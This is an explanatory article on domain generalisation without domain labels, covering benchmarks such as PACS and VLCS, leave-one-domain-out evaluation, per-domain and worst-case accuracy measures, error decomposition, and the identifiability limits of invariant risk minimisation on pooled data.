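# Domain generalisation without domain labels: why classifiers fail on unseen domains and how the failures are measured

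## The problem of several sources, no domain labels and an unseen target

An image classifier learns from pictures whose classes are known to sort new pictures into those classes. Suppose a developer trains one on a pooled collection of photographs, paintings and cartoons of seven kinds of thing (dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people), then runs it on sketches of the same seven kinds. The classifier usually makes far more mistakes on the sketches than it would on new photographs, paintings and cartoons, even though people can recognise a horse in any of these styles. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) assembled the images for this test. A standard network of the time got 54% of the sketches right after training on the other three styles.

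Each of the four styles is a domain, meaning a set of data collected under one condition, such as one style, camera, phone position, hospital or user. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) defines a domain as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and class labels Y, which fixes how often each input occurs with each class. Some papers call a domain an "environment". The source domains supply the training data, and the target domain is the unseen one on which the model has to work.

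A domain label records which domain an example came from. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a categorical variable, for instance the name of the dataset. A cartoon of a horse has the class label "horse" and the domain label "cartoon". With domain labels, a training set consists of triples (x, y, d), where x is the image, y its class and d its domain. Without them it consists of pairs (x, y), so the learning algorithm receives images in three styles with no record of which style each image has.

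### Generalisation and adaptation

Domain generalisation means training a model on several source domains to work on a target domain from which no data, labelled or unlabelled, is available during training. Domain adaptation is easier because the developer already has unlabelled examples from the target. For example, an algorithm given unlabelled sketches could detect that they lack colour and consist mostly of thin lines, and adjust its internal features to suit.

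The original application shows why adaptation is not always practical. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, studied blood samples run through a flow cytometer, a machine that measures the properties of individual cells. An expert then sorts each patient's cells into types, for example lymphocytes and everything else, which takes a long time. The aim was a classifier that could sort cells from patients who were not in the training data. Muandet and colleagues point out that adaptation would require retraining for every new patient. *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (2026), on estimating the number of people in a picture, adds that target data may be private or may keep changing. According to the survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), *Domain Generalization*,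 the 2011 paper was the first to state the problem formally, and Muandet and colleagues named it two years later.

The two problems also have different goals. Adaptation aims for low error on one particular target. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of generalisation as low expected error on a new domain drawn at random. The approach of Blanchard and colleagues has something in common with adaptation, because their classifier uses the whole unlabelled sample from the new patient when it predicts, though not in training. Most later work predicts from one input at a time instead.

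Without data from the target, an assumption has to connect it to the sources. Muandet and colleagues assume that all domains, including the target, come from one underlying distribution over domains, so that a new patient is one more draw from the same population. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, require only that some statistical regularity hold in both the sources and the target, and methods differ in which regularity they assume. *Rural Readiness* (2026) works out what can be guaranteed without any such assumption. It considers every classifier in a given class whose error stays below some threshold on each source. The source data alone support no better guarantee for an arbitrary target than the target error of the worst of these classifiers. Two classifiers that do equally well on photographs, paintings and cartoons can perform very differently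 on sketches, and the training data give no reason to choose the better one.

### What can change from one domain to another

The joint distribution of inputs X and classes Y can be written as P(X) · P(Y | X), the frequency of each input times the probability of each class given that input, or as P(Y) · P(X | Y), the frequency of each class times the distribution of inputs within it. Domains can therefore differ in their inputs, their class frequencies, or the relation between input and class.

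Going from photographs to sketches changes the distribution of the inputs, P(X). Colour and texture disappear, but a picture of a horse is still a picture of a horse. This change can still hurt a classifier, which Muandet and colleagues explain by the limits of the model. If the learning algorithm cannot represent the true relation exactly, it learns an approximation that suits the inputs it was given, and the approximation can be poor elsewhere. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve can be far from the curve outside that stretch.

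In the blood-cell problem, the class frequencies, P(Y), change because the mix of cell types can differ dramatically between patients. This can also change the relation between input and class. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain set of measurements is four times as common among lymphocytes as among other cells. If half of a patient's cells are lymphocytes, a cell with those measurements has an 80% chance of being a lymphocyte. If one in ten is a lymphocyte, the chance falls to about 31%, and the best guess is that the cell is of another type. The effect shrinks when the measurements alone nearly determine the cell type. Muandet and colleagues assume roughly this when they treat cell type as a stable function of a cell's chemical attributes.

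The relation P(Y | X) can also change between domains. Zhu and colleagues give the example of people who label sentences as offensive or inoffensive. Two annotators may label the same sentence differently, so if each annotator is a domain, the correct label depends on the domain. No classifier that receives only the sentence can match both annotators' labels, and more source data of the same kind will not fix this. If only the inputs change, one classifier could still suit every domain.

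### Where the domain labels are missing, and why

Matsuura and Harada (2020) named the version of the problem without domain labels in the title of their paper, *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*. The domains are "latent" because they exist in the data but nobody has recorded them. Some earlier methods also worked without the labels. One of these trains a network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the training images, but it makes no use of the fact that the pool contains several domains. Matsuura and Harada's method groups images by style and uses the groups as pseudo-domains in place of the missing labels.

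"Without domain labels" can refer to three different stages of the work, and it matters which one is meant.

- In training, many methods need d for every example. One common design adds a second network that tries to guess the domain from the classifier's internal features, and trains the features to defeat it. Without d there is nothing for the second network to guess.
- In the choice of settings, such as the learning rate or the moment to stop training, a developer can always set aside a random part of the pool and keep the version that does best on it. Holding out one whole source domain at a time, to imitate the arrival of a new domain, requires the labels.
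- In the final evaluation, somebody has to know which examples belong to the target. Otherwise there is no unseen domain to test on, only a random sample of the same mixture.

Matsuura and Harada withhold domain labels in training and in choosing the final model, but the benchmark's labels still determine which images form the test set. This is the usual arrangement in research on the problem. It is easy to overstate how little a method relies on domain labels. Mucsányi and colleagues call known domain labels a hidden assumption that few papers discuss, and advise readers to compare methods by the information they use rather than by the name of the setting a paper claims.

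Domain labels are most often missing because of how people now collect data. In Matsuura and Harada's example, an image search for "dog" returns close-ups of faces, whole dogs outdoors and drawings, without labels to tell them apart. Adding the labels by hand takes time and money, and in larger collections it becomes hard to say what the labels should be. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) starts from a single large dataset of photographs with no explicit source domains, so it uses one model to propose 512 image styles, such as pixel art, and another to generate eight pictures in each.

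Privacy can also make domain labels unavailable. Zhou and colleagues list a speech dataset with 1,888 domains, one per speaker, and in medical work a domain is often a patient. The domain label then identifies a person, so a hospital that removes identifiers from its records before sharing them also removes the domain labels. Coarser information may remain, as in the cases Zhu and colleagues consider, where the annotator's identity is unavailable but a demographic detail such as age is known.

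Even with unlimited time and full access, there may be no agreed way to divide the data. The dog pictures could be grouped by style, framing, background or pose, and each grouping gives different domains. Matsuura and Harada chose style because they expected it to cause the worst mismatches, though they granted that the other factors could matter. A division that helps a classifier with sketches may not help it with images from a new camera.

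### Plain pooled training

The simplest response to missing domain labels is to do without them. Plain pooled training merges all the source data and minimises the average error, ignoring domains. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the classifier f that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula does not include d. Here n is the number of training examples in the pool, and ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction f(xᵢ) gets further from the correct class yᵢ.

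Papers often write the pooled baseline a little differently. Li and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, average the loss within each domain, then average over domains. In a pool of 4,000 cartoons and 1,000 photographs, this gives each photograph four times the weight of each cartoon. Computing those weights requires domain labels. DomainBed, the testbed Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to compare methods under equal conditions, also uses domain labels, because it gives every algorithm one batch per source domain at each training step. The pooled baseline's results on a benchmark may therefore be affected by domain labels even though its loss ignores them. The size of the effect depends on how uneven the domains are.

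In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the best classifier that pooled training can produce picks, for each input, the class that is most probable on average across all the domains. That class is correct in every domain if the domains agree on the relation between input and class, but it is only the majority's choice if annotators disagree.

### The leave-one-domain-out test

Researchers measure how well a model does on unseen domains by holding out a domain they already have. In the leave-one-domain-out test, each domain in turn is the target while a model trains on the others, and each run is called a fold. The PACS dataset, collected by Li and colleagues, has four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch), so the test has four folds.

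1. Put all the sketches aside. They play no part in training or in the choice of settings.
2. Merge the photographs, paintings and cartoons. For the version without domain labels, delete the record of which image came from which style.
3. Split the merged images at random, nine tenths for training and one tenth for validation.
4. Take a network that has already learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and continue its training on the nine tenths. Keep the version that scores best on the remaining tenth.
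5. Run that version on all the sketches and record the share it gets right.
6. Start again with the cartoons as the target, then the paintings, then the photographs.

This produces four models and four accuracies, one per unseen style, and papers usually report the average accuracy as the main result. The table gives the results of pooled training from two studies, in per cent.

| Unseen style | Li and colleagues | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz |
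|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 63.3 | 88.1 |
| Cartoon | 63.1 | 77.9 |
| Photo | 87.7 | 97.8 |
| Sketch | 54.1 | 79.1 |
| Average | 67.1 | 85.7 |

Neither column uses a technique designed for unseen domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their higher figures come from a larger network, random changes to the training images (crops, flips, altered colours) and a more careful search for settings. They also hold back a fifth of each domain instead of a tenth, try twenty random combinations of settings for each fold, and repeat the whole study three times. Photographs are the easiest target in both columns, and the best and worst styles differ by about twenty points or more, which the averages don't show. Every researcher who reuses the same four styles learns a little about the supposedly unseen one, which weakens the test.

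### The usual image benchmarks

Five collections recur in the literature. The counts below come from *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

- PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, and its four domains are styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch.
- VLCS has 10,729 photographs in five classes (bird, car, chair, dog, person), and its domains are the four older datasets that supplied them, each with its own habits of selection and framing.
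- OfficeHome has 15,588 images in 65 classes of everyday objects, divided into art, clipart, product pictures without a background, and ordinary camera photographs.
- Terra Incognita has 24,788 pictures of wild animals in ten classes, and its domains are four places where automatic cameras stood.
- DomainNet is much the largest, with 586,575 images in 345 classes and six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches.

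The difficulty varies considerably between benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that training a model only on the other domains, rather than on the test domain itself, lowered its accuracy by an average of 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS. Differences between sets of photographs, such as the four in VLCS, can still be severe. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a person detector scored 99.6% on the dataset that trained it and 11.8% on another, both of them in VLCS.

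All five benchmarks mainly test a change in the inputs. Zhu and colleagues observe that a single classifier can serve every domain on the standard vision benchmarks, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz judge that knowing an image's domain in these datasets probably doesn't help determine the true mapping from image to label. A good score on PACS is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on data in which annotators or hospitals assign labels differently.

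Researchers also disagree about whether the style benchmarks pose a realistic problem. Li and colleagues built PACS because they thought the photo-only benchmarks were artificial. They argued that photographs are so plentiful that researchers could collect more from the target domain, whereas sketches and particular styles of art are scarce. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz apply the same argument to the style benchmarks, writing that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a small set of them. They suggest medical images from different hospitals or self-driving cars in different cities as better tests.

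## How failures on unseen domains are measured

Averaging over folds is only one way to summarise the results of a leave-one-domain-out test, and the choice of measure can change which classifier ranks first. In the table below, A(d) is a classifier's accuracy on target domain d, n(d) is the number of test images in that domain, and D is the number of target domains. R(d) is the accuracy on d of a reference model trained on other images from d.

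| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Per-domain accuracy | A(d) = correct predictions in d / n(d) | How well does the classifier do on this domain? |
| Equal-weight mean | (1/D) · Σ A(d) | What accuracy should one expect on a domain picked at random from those tested? |
| Image-weighted mean | Σ n(d) · A(d) / Σ n(d) | What accuracy should one expect on an image picked at random from all the test images? |
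| Worst-domain accuracy | min A(d) | How low does accuracy fall on any tested domain? |
| Low percentile, such as the 10th | the highest a for which A(d) ≥ a in at least 90% of domains | What accuracy does the classifier reach on nine domains out of ten? |
| Gap to the in-domain reference | R(d) − A(d) | How much accuracy does the lack of training data from d cost? |

Each fold has its own classifier, so the mean accuracy over folds describes the training method rather than any single classifier that a developer could deploy.

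### The measures on PACS and VLCS

The DomainBed scores for plain pooled training on PACS, given earlier, come from the testbed's first version, of July 2020. (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give the cartoon score as 77.9 in their appendix and 78.0 in their summary, presumably because of rounding; the sums below use 78.0.) With the styles in the order painting, cartoon, photograph, sketch, the equal-weight mean is

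(88.1 + 78.0 + 97.8 + 79.1) / 4 ≈ 85.7

PACS has 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons, 1,670 photographs and 3,929 sketches, so the image-weighted mean is

(2,048 · 88.1 + 2,344 · 78.0 + 1,670 · 97.8 + 3,929 · 79.1) / 9,991 ≈ 83.8

Accuracy over all images (83.8%) is lower than the equal-weight mean (85.7%) because sketches, one of the two hard styles, make up 39% of the images but only a quarter of the equal-weight mean. The mixture of styles depends on how many pictures Li and colleagues happened to collect in each, so for a user with a different mixture, 83.8% is no better a forecast than 85.7%. The worst-domain accuracy is 78.0%, on cartoons.

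On VLCS the same method scored 97.6% on Caltech101, 63.3% on LabelMe, 72.2% on SUN09 and 76.4% on VOC2007. The equal-weight mean is 77.4%, and weighting by the number of images (1,415, 2,656, 3,282 and 3,376 respectively) gives 74.7%. LabelMe, the worst domain, is 14 points below the equal-weight mean. Caltech101 raises that mean considerably, since the other three collections average only 70.6%.

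Worst-domain accuracy is noisier than the mean because it depends on a single domain. DomainBed's cartoon and sketch scores are only about a point apart, with standard errors of 1.3 and 0.9 points, so either style could be the harder one. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints later DomainBed results in which cartoon accuracy has risen to 80.8% and sketches are the worst domain at 79.3%, while the mean has barely changed, at 85.5%. Measured worst-domain accuracy also tends to be slightly too low, because taking the minimum favours domains that scored low by chance.

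### What means and minima leave out

Suppose one classifier gets 30% of inputs wrong in every domain, while another makes no mistakes in half of the domains and gets 50% wrong in the other half. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) points out that plain pooled training would choose the second, because its average error is lower, at 25%. A user who does not know which half the next domain will fall into might well prefer the first.

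*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares fake-news detectors on Weibo21, a Chinese dataset in which each domain is a topic. Two detectors had almost the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracies on their worst topics were 86.96% and 89.66%. A third detector averaged 88.65%, but its accuracy was 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science.

Worst-domain accuracy can also mislead. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) tested several methods on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits with two classes and three domains. The link between colour and class is reversed in the third domain.

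| Method | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooled training | 71.8 | 72.8 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| Adaptive Risk Minimization | 81.9 | 74.5 | 10.2 | 55.6 |
| TCRI | 54.7 | 60.1 | 53.0 | 55.9 |

Adaptive Risk Minimization, a method that learns to adjust to new domains, has a higher mean accuracy than plain pooled training, mostly because of the first domain. TCRI, the method Salaudeen and Koyejo propose, has nearly the same mean and a far higher worst-domain accuracy. But random guessing would score about 50% on all three domains, so a worst-domain accuracy of 53.0% is only slightly better than chance. Salaudeen and Koyejo also built a two-class version of PACS in which style is a misleading cue to class. On it, a variant of TCRI raised worst-domain accuracy from 31.2% to 62.3%, while accuracy on photographs fell from 97.6% to 65.0%. They accept this loss and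 recommend the method only where the target may differ a lot from the sources.

A low percentile is a compromise between the mean and the minimum. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that methods aimed at the worst domain tend to be too cautious, because the worst case is unlikely to occur. Like Muandet and colleagues, they assume that domains come from a probability distribution, for instance over the hospitals that might buy a system. They then look for the classifier with the smallest error level t that satisfies

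Pr(error on a random domain ≤ t) ≥ α

An α of 0.9 corresponds to the 10th percentile of accuracy across domains, 0.5 to the median domain, and 1 to the worst case among domains that have some chance of occurring.

Estimating a percentile takes many domains. With four, the 10th percentile as defined above is the lowest score. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true percentile as both the number of examples per domain and the number of domains grow. More pictures in the same four styles would reduce the error from having few examples per domain, but not the error from having few domains. The 10th percentile suits datasets with many domains, such as the product reviews in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts. Each reviewer is a domain in that dataset.

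*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, argues that reporting only the average or only the worst error can mislead. It suggests that DomainBed found little difference between methods partly because it looked at averages. That may be right, but the usual image benchmarks have only four to six domains each, too few to estimate well how much errors vary across domains.

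### Hard targets and failures to generalise

A classifier may score low on an unseen domain because it learned something that does not carry over or because the domain is hard for any model. *WILDS* gives the example of detecting individual heads of wheat, which is harder where the crop grows densely. A model trained on European fields might therefore do worse in North America even if the domain shift itself did no harm. Researchers often compare accuracy on the unseen domain with accuracy on new images from the source domains, but that comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

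An in-domain reference, which is a model trained on the unseen domain itself, can show whether a classifier's low accuracy comes from a hard domain or from a lack of training data from that domain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier gets 60% right on each of two unseen domains. A model trained on the first domain gets 62% there, and a model trained on the second gets 95% there. The first domain is hard, and the lack of training data from it lowered the classifier's accuracy by only two points. On the second domain, the lack of training data lowered it by 35 points.

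This comparison is hard to make fair in practice, because the reference model needs about as much training data as the classifier it is compared with. On PACS, a reference for photographs would have fewer than 1,670 training images, against 8,321 in the other three styles. It could easily do worse than a model trained on those three styles, which would make the gap negative. For the same reason, *WILDS* does not train a reference on the target alone for any of its datasets. Where possible, it replaces part of the source data with target data, keeps the training set at about the same size, and tests on the target.

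On wheat, this reference reached 63.3%, 13.7 points above the 49.6% reached by the model with no data from the target countries. Even with the target in the training data, more than two thirds of the distance from 49.6% to a perfect score remained. That remainder probably overstates how hard the target is, because the reference model has to fit the sources and the target at once. *WILDS* also kept the settings chosen for the shifted test, which lowers the reference slightly.

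If there are many domains and they are randomly divided between training and testing, as with camera traps, accuracy on new images from the source domains is a reasonable substitute.

The 2017 figures from Li and colleagues are a rough guide to the gaps on PACS and VLCS. The drop in performance from training only on the other domains was about twice as large on PACS as on VLCS. Yet in the first version of DomainBed, plain pooled training scored lower on VLCS than on PACS. If the ordering of the gaps still holds for the newer and larger network, much of the low score on VLCS comes from photographs that are hard to classify even after training on their own collection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether modern pooled training already performs as well as possible on these benchmarks, and how to establish an upper bound. An in-domain reference gives an approximate answer, although a better model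 or more data could beat it.

### Splitting the error into four parts

The gap to the reference measures the size of a failure but doesn't show where in the network it occurs. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) try to locate the failure. They divide a neural network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which turns those numbers into a class. After training, they keep the feature extractor fixed, fit new final layers, and compare four error rates.

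1. E0 is the trained network's error on the source domains.
2. E1 is the error on the target of a new final layer that learns from labelled target images alone.
3. E2 is the error on the target of a new final layer that learns from source and target images together.
4. E3 is the trained network's error on the target, which is the ordinary test error.

The target error is then the sum of four differences:

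E3 = E0 + (E1 − E0) + (E2 − E1) + (E3 − E2)

The last column below shows the parts for a network with invented error rates of 2%, 10%, 14% and 25%.

| Part | Name in the paper | What a large value means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Training set underfitting | The network has not learned even the source domains. | 2 |
| E1 − E0 | Test set inseparability | The features do not separate the classes in the target, whatever final layer is used. | 8 |
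| E2 − E1 | Training-test misalignment | The features separate the classes in the target, but no single final layer suits both sources and target. | 4 |
| E3 − E2 | Classifier non-invariance | A final layer that suits both exists, but training on the sources did not find it. | 11 |

To estimate E1 and E2, Galstyan and colleagues fit logistic regressions to the outputs of the last hidden layer, using one portion of each domain for fitting and another for measuring. They did most of the analysis on a separate validation domain to avoid looking at the test domain. The parts of the error can be negative, because a logistic regression may miss the best final layer or because the target may be easier than the sources. They prove that, under certain conditions, each part is zero or more on average over random divisions of the domains into sources and targets. For E2, one condition is an equal number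 of sources and targets. A leave-one-domain-out test does not meet this condition, and a single target may be easy to separate on its own even when no one final layer suits all the sources.

They applied the method to two datasets, the first a variant of Colored MNIST in which each domain has its own random colour for every digit. Here the first two parts of the error were close to zero. The features still separated the digits within each domain, but their arrangement differed from one domain to the next, and the error on the unseen domain was usually above 80%. Only one method succeeded, by penalising information about the domain in the features. At the right strength, the penalty brought the error on unseen data down to 9%, the same as on the sources. With a weaker penalty, the total error stayed above 70% throughout training, which hid a change in its make-up from mostly underfitting to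 a mixture of the other three parts.

The second dataset, Camelyon17, has about 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Three hospitals are sources, one is for validation and one is for testing. The classifier decides whether each image contains tumour tissue. Among the networks that did well overall, inseparability was the largest part of the error on the validation hospital, and it varied widely between random restarts. On the test hospital, the final layer was the biggest problem early in training. Further training made the features of different hospitals more alike but worse at separating tumour from normal tissue in the unseen hospitals.

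Galstyan and colleagues took a network that had learned from ImageNet photographs without class labels, froze its features, and trained a final layer on the three source hospitals. Its error on the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch, and fell to 7.0% without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On the validation hospital, the error was 13.8% with frozen features, 16.4% for the network trained from scratch, and 9.7% with frozen features and no weight decay. The two networks also differed in design and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing. It covers only two unseen hospitals, and the researchers acknowledge that they looked at the test hospital during the analysis.

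*WILDS* reports that plain pooled training on Camelyon17 got 93.2% on the source hospitals and 70.3% on the test hospital, but leaves open whether the test hospital was simply harder. Difficulty explains little of the drop, since a final layer that never trained on the test hospital can reach 93% there.

Galstyan and colleagues also measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify an image's domain from its features alone. Many methods are designed to prevent this. On Colored MNIST, error on unseen data tended to be higher when the classifier identified domains more accurately (a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5), but on Camelyon17 there was no correlation.

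The breakdown assumes that the classes are equally frequent in every domain, which is why Galstyan and colleagues chose Camelyon17, a dataset balanced in this way. If a target contains more examples of the easy classes, its error may be low even though the shift harmed the classifier. The inseparability part, E1, also does not distinguish poor features from a hard target. If a quarter of the target's labels are wrong, E1 will be high even with perfect features. Telling these cases apart still requires a full in-domain reference, which learns its own features from the target.

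### Domain labels in the test data

Nearly all of these measures require domain labels at test time, even if training used none. Worst-domain accuracy, the percentiles and the equal-weight mean are all computed from per-domain accuracy. The in-domain reference and the error breakdown also need labelled images from a known target. Without a record of each image's style, the only overall accuracy one could report for the 9,991 PACS predictions above would be the image-weighted 83.8%.

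The overall error limits how high any group's error can be. If the overall error is ε and a group makes up a share p of the test images, the group's error is at most ε/p, reached when every mistake falls inside the group. With an overall error of 16.2%, the error on sketches, which are 39% of the images, could be as high as 41%. The error on photographs, which are 17% of the images, could be as high as 97%, but is actually 2.2%. The limit is therefore of little use for small domains. *WILDS* describes a related training approach that minimises the error of the worst subpopulation of a given size, whichever examples it contains, which gives some protection to every domain at least that large.

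Per-class accuracy can be computed from class labels alone. It can show that a classifier fails on one kind of animal, but not that it fails at one location.

Another option is to search the test data for groups on which models fail. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* introduces OODSelect, an algorithm that compares many trained models and looks for test examples on which the best models on familiar data do worst. It needs class labels but no domain labels within the test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, although their average performance there was high. MIT IMES's copy of the article says that the researchers set aside the examples models most often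 got wrong, so that they would not mistake hard cases for failures caused by a misleading cue. Because the search selects examples that show this pattern, the groups it finds need to be checked on models that were not used in the search.

Adding domain labels to a test sample is often practical even when labelling the whole training pool is not. If a classifier is about 80% accurate on 400 test images from a domain, the standard error of that accuracy is about two percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap like the one between photographs and cartoons on PACS.

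## What pooled data can and cannot reveal in theory

Galstyan and colleagues found networks for which some final layer would have suited both the source and target domains, but training on the sources did not find it. One possible reason is that the network relied on a cue that is correlated with the class in the source domains but not in the target. A better training algorithm can avoid such cues only if the training data contain enough information to identify them.

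An invariant feature has the same relation to the class in every domain, while a spurious feature's relation to the class changes between domains. For example, if an automatic camera beside a river photographs mostly ducks against water, water predicts "duck" at that camera but not at one in a forest. A duck's bill predicts "duck" at both. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) define invariant features causally, as the direct causes of the class. The probability of the class given its direct causes stays the same whatever else changes, as long as nothing interferes with the class itself.

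### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019, uses domain labels to look for invariant features. It divides a classifier into a feature extractor Φ, which turns an input into features, and a predictor ω, which turns the features into class probabilities. If Rᵉ(ω, Φ) is the average loss in source domain e, IRM solves this problem:

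minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(ω, Φ) over Φ and ω, subject to the condition that, in every source domain e, no other predictor ω′ has a lower loss Rᵉ(ω′, Φ)

The condition requires one predictor to be the best in every domain, given the features. If Φ includes information about the water, the best predictor for the river camera gives water a large weight but the best one for the forest camera does not, so no single ω meets the condition. Useless features can also meet it, because if the classes are equally frequent in every domain, the best guess from such features is the same everywhere. IRM therefore minimises total loss over the solutions that meet the condition.

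Checking the condition requires the loss in each domain separately, and so requires domain labels.

### Two explanations for the same pooled data

Lin and colleagues use a small example to show what goes wrong without domain labels. Each picture has a shape X1, a colour X2 and a class Y, each either 0 or 1. Half of the pictures come from one domain and half from another. Two different processes could have generated them.

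- **Stable shape.** Shape matches the class 75% of the time in both domains. Colour matches it 80% of the time in domain 1 and 90% in domain 2, or 85% on average.
- **Stable colour.** Colour matches the class 85% of the time in both domains. Shape matches it 80% of the time in domain 1 and 70% in domain 2, or 75% on average.

In both processes, shape matches the class independently of whether colour does, so the probability of each combination is a product. With a stable shape, for instance, both features match the class with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.600 in domain 1 and 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 in domain 2, an average of 0.6375. The table gives the other products.

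| What matches the class | Stable shape, domain 1 | Stable shape, domain 2 | Stable colour, domain 1 | Stable colour, domain 2 | Pool, either process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

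The two processes have the same pooled probabilities in every row. Each row also splits evenly between the two classes, so the complete pooled distributions of X1, X2 and Y are identical, and no analysis of the pooled data could tell the processes apart.

Domain labels make it possible to tell the two processes apart by comparing how often shape matches the class in each domain. Under the stable-shape process, the probability of a match is 0.600 + 0.150 = 0.75 in domain 1 and 0.675 + 0.075 = 0.75 in domain 2. Under the stable-colour process, it is 0.80 in domain 1 and 0.70 in domain 2.

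The difference matters when the target domain is unlike the sources. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right more often (0.2125 against 0.1125), so plain pooled training learns to follow colour and gets 85% of the pool right. Suppose the unstable feature matches the class only 10% of the time in the target. The classifier that follows colour still gets 85% right if colour is the stable feature, but only 10% if shape is. A classifier that follows shape gets 75% right if shape is stable and 10% if colour is. Lin and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits generated in both ways and also found that the results depended on which process generated the data.

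The example also shows that IRM's condition has to apply to probabilities and not just to the choice of class. Under the stable-shape process, following colour makes the fewest mistakes in both source domains, so IRM would accept it if only the number of mistakes counted. But when the features disagree, colour is right 57% of the time in domain 1 (0.200 out of 0.350) and 75% in domain 2 (0.225 out of 0.300). A loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as cross-entropy, is sensitive to this difference.

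### The general theorem

Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends the example to almost any pooled data. Under a mild technical condition, any pooled distribution P(X, Y) that arises from invariant features X_v and spurious features X_s can also be generated exactly by another process with different invariant features. At least one of these is spurious in the original process. The proof constructs the second process by swapping the roles of the features.

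1. Take the old spurious features X_s as the new invariant features.
2. Draw the class from its old distribution given X_s. A random number η between 0 and 1 is enough for this: choose the smallest y for which P(Y ≤ y | X_s) is at least η.
3. Draw the new spurious features from the old distribution of X_v given Y and X_s, using a second random number.

The resulting distribution is P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s), which equals the original P(X_v, X_s, Y). If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them. This construction gives a process for the pool as a whole. To obtain domains in which the demoted feature varies, one can divide its rate unevenly between them, as the example divides 75% into 80% and 70%.

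Because the two processes produce the same distribution, collecting more pooled examples does not help tell them apart. An algorithm can find the invariant features in pooled data only if it assumes something that rules out the alternatives. Many methods make such assumptions without stating them. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), for instance, trains an ordinary classifier, then uses its behaviour to divide the data into pseudo-domains. Lin and colleagues point out that this works if the ordinary classifier relies mainly on spurious features. In the example it relies on colour, which is the right starting point for EIIL under only one of the two processes.

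### Side information such as time and place

Even when nobody recorded the domains, there may be other information about each example, such as when or where someone took a photograph. Lin and colleagues call this side information z and propose a method, also named ZIN, that uses z to divide the pool into groups. A function ρ assigns each example to the groups, and its only input is z. The method then solves

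min over Φ, ω · max over ρ, ω₁, …, ω_G of R(ω, Φ) + λ · Σ_g [R_g(ω, Φ) − R_g(ω_g, Φ)]

Here R is the average loss over the pool, R_g is the part of it that comes from group g, G is the number of groups and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each ω_g is a predictor fitted to group g alone. If ω_g has a lower loss in group g than the shared predictor ω, then ω is not the best predictor there and the features fail IRM's condition. The bracket measures the difference between the two losses. The maximisation over ρ searches for the grouping in which the current features look least stable, and the minimisation searches for features that remain stable under that grouping.

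Lin and colleagues prove that the method selects exactly the invariant features if z meets two conditions. They state the conditions in terms of H(Y | ·), the lowest average loss any classifier can achieve with the given information.

- H(Y | X_v, ρ(z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ. Once the invariant features are known, no grouping based on z may help to predict the class.
- For every spurious feature, some grouping ρ lowers the loss by at least a fixed amount C > 0. In other words, z must reveal the instability of each spurious feature.

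The method discards invariant features if the first condition fails and keeps spurious ones if the second fails. The two conditions are therefore necessary as well as sufficient under some further assumptions, such as that every feature adds information about the class.

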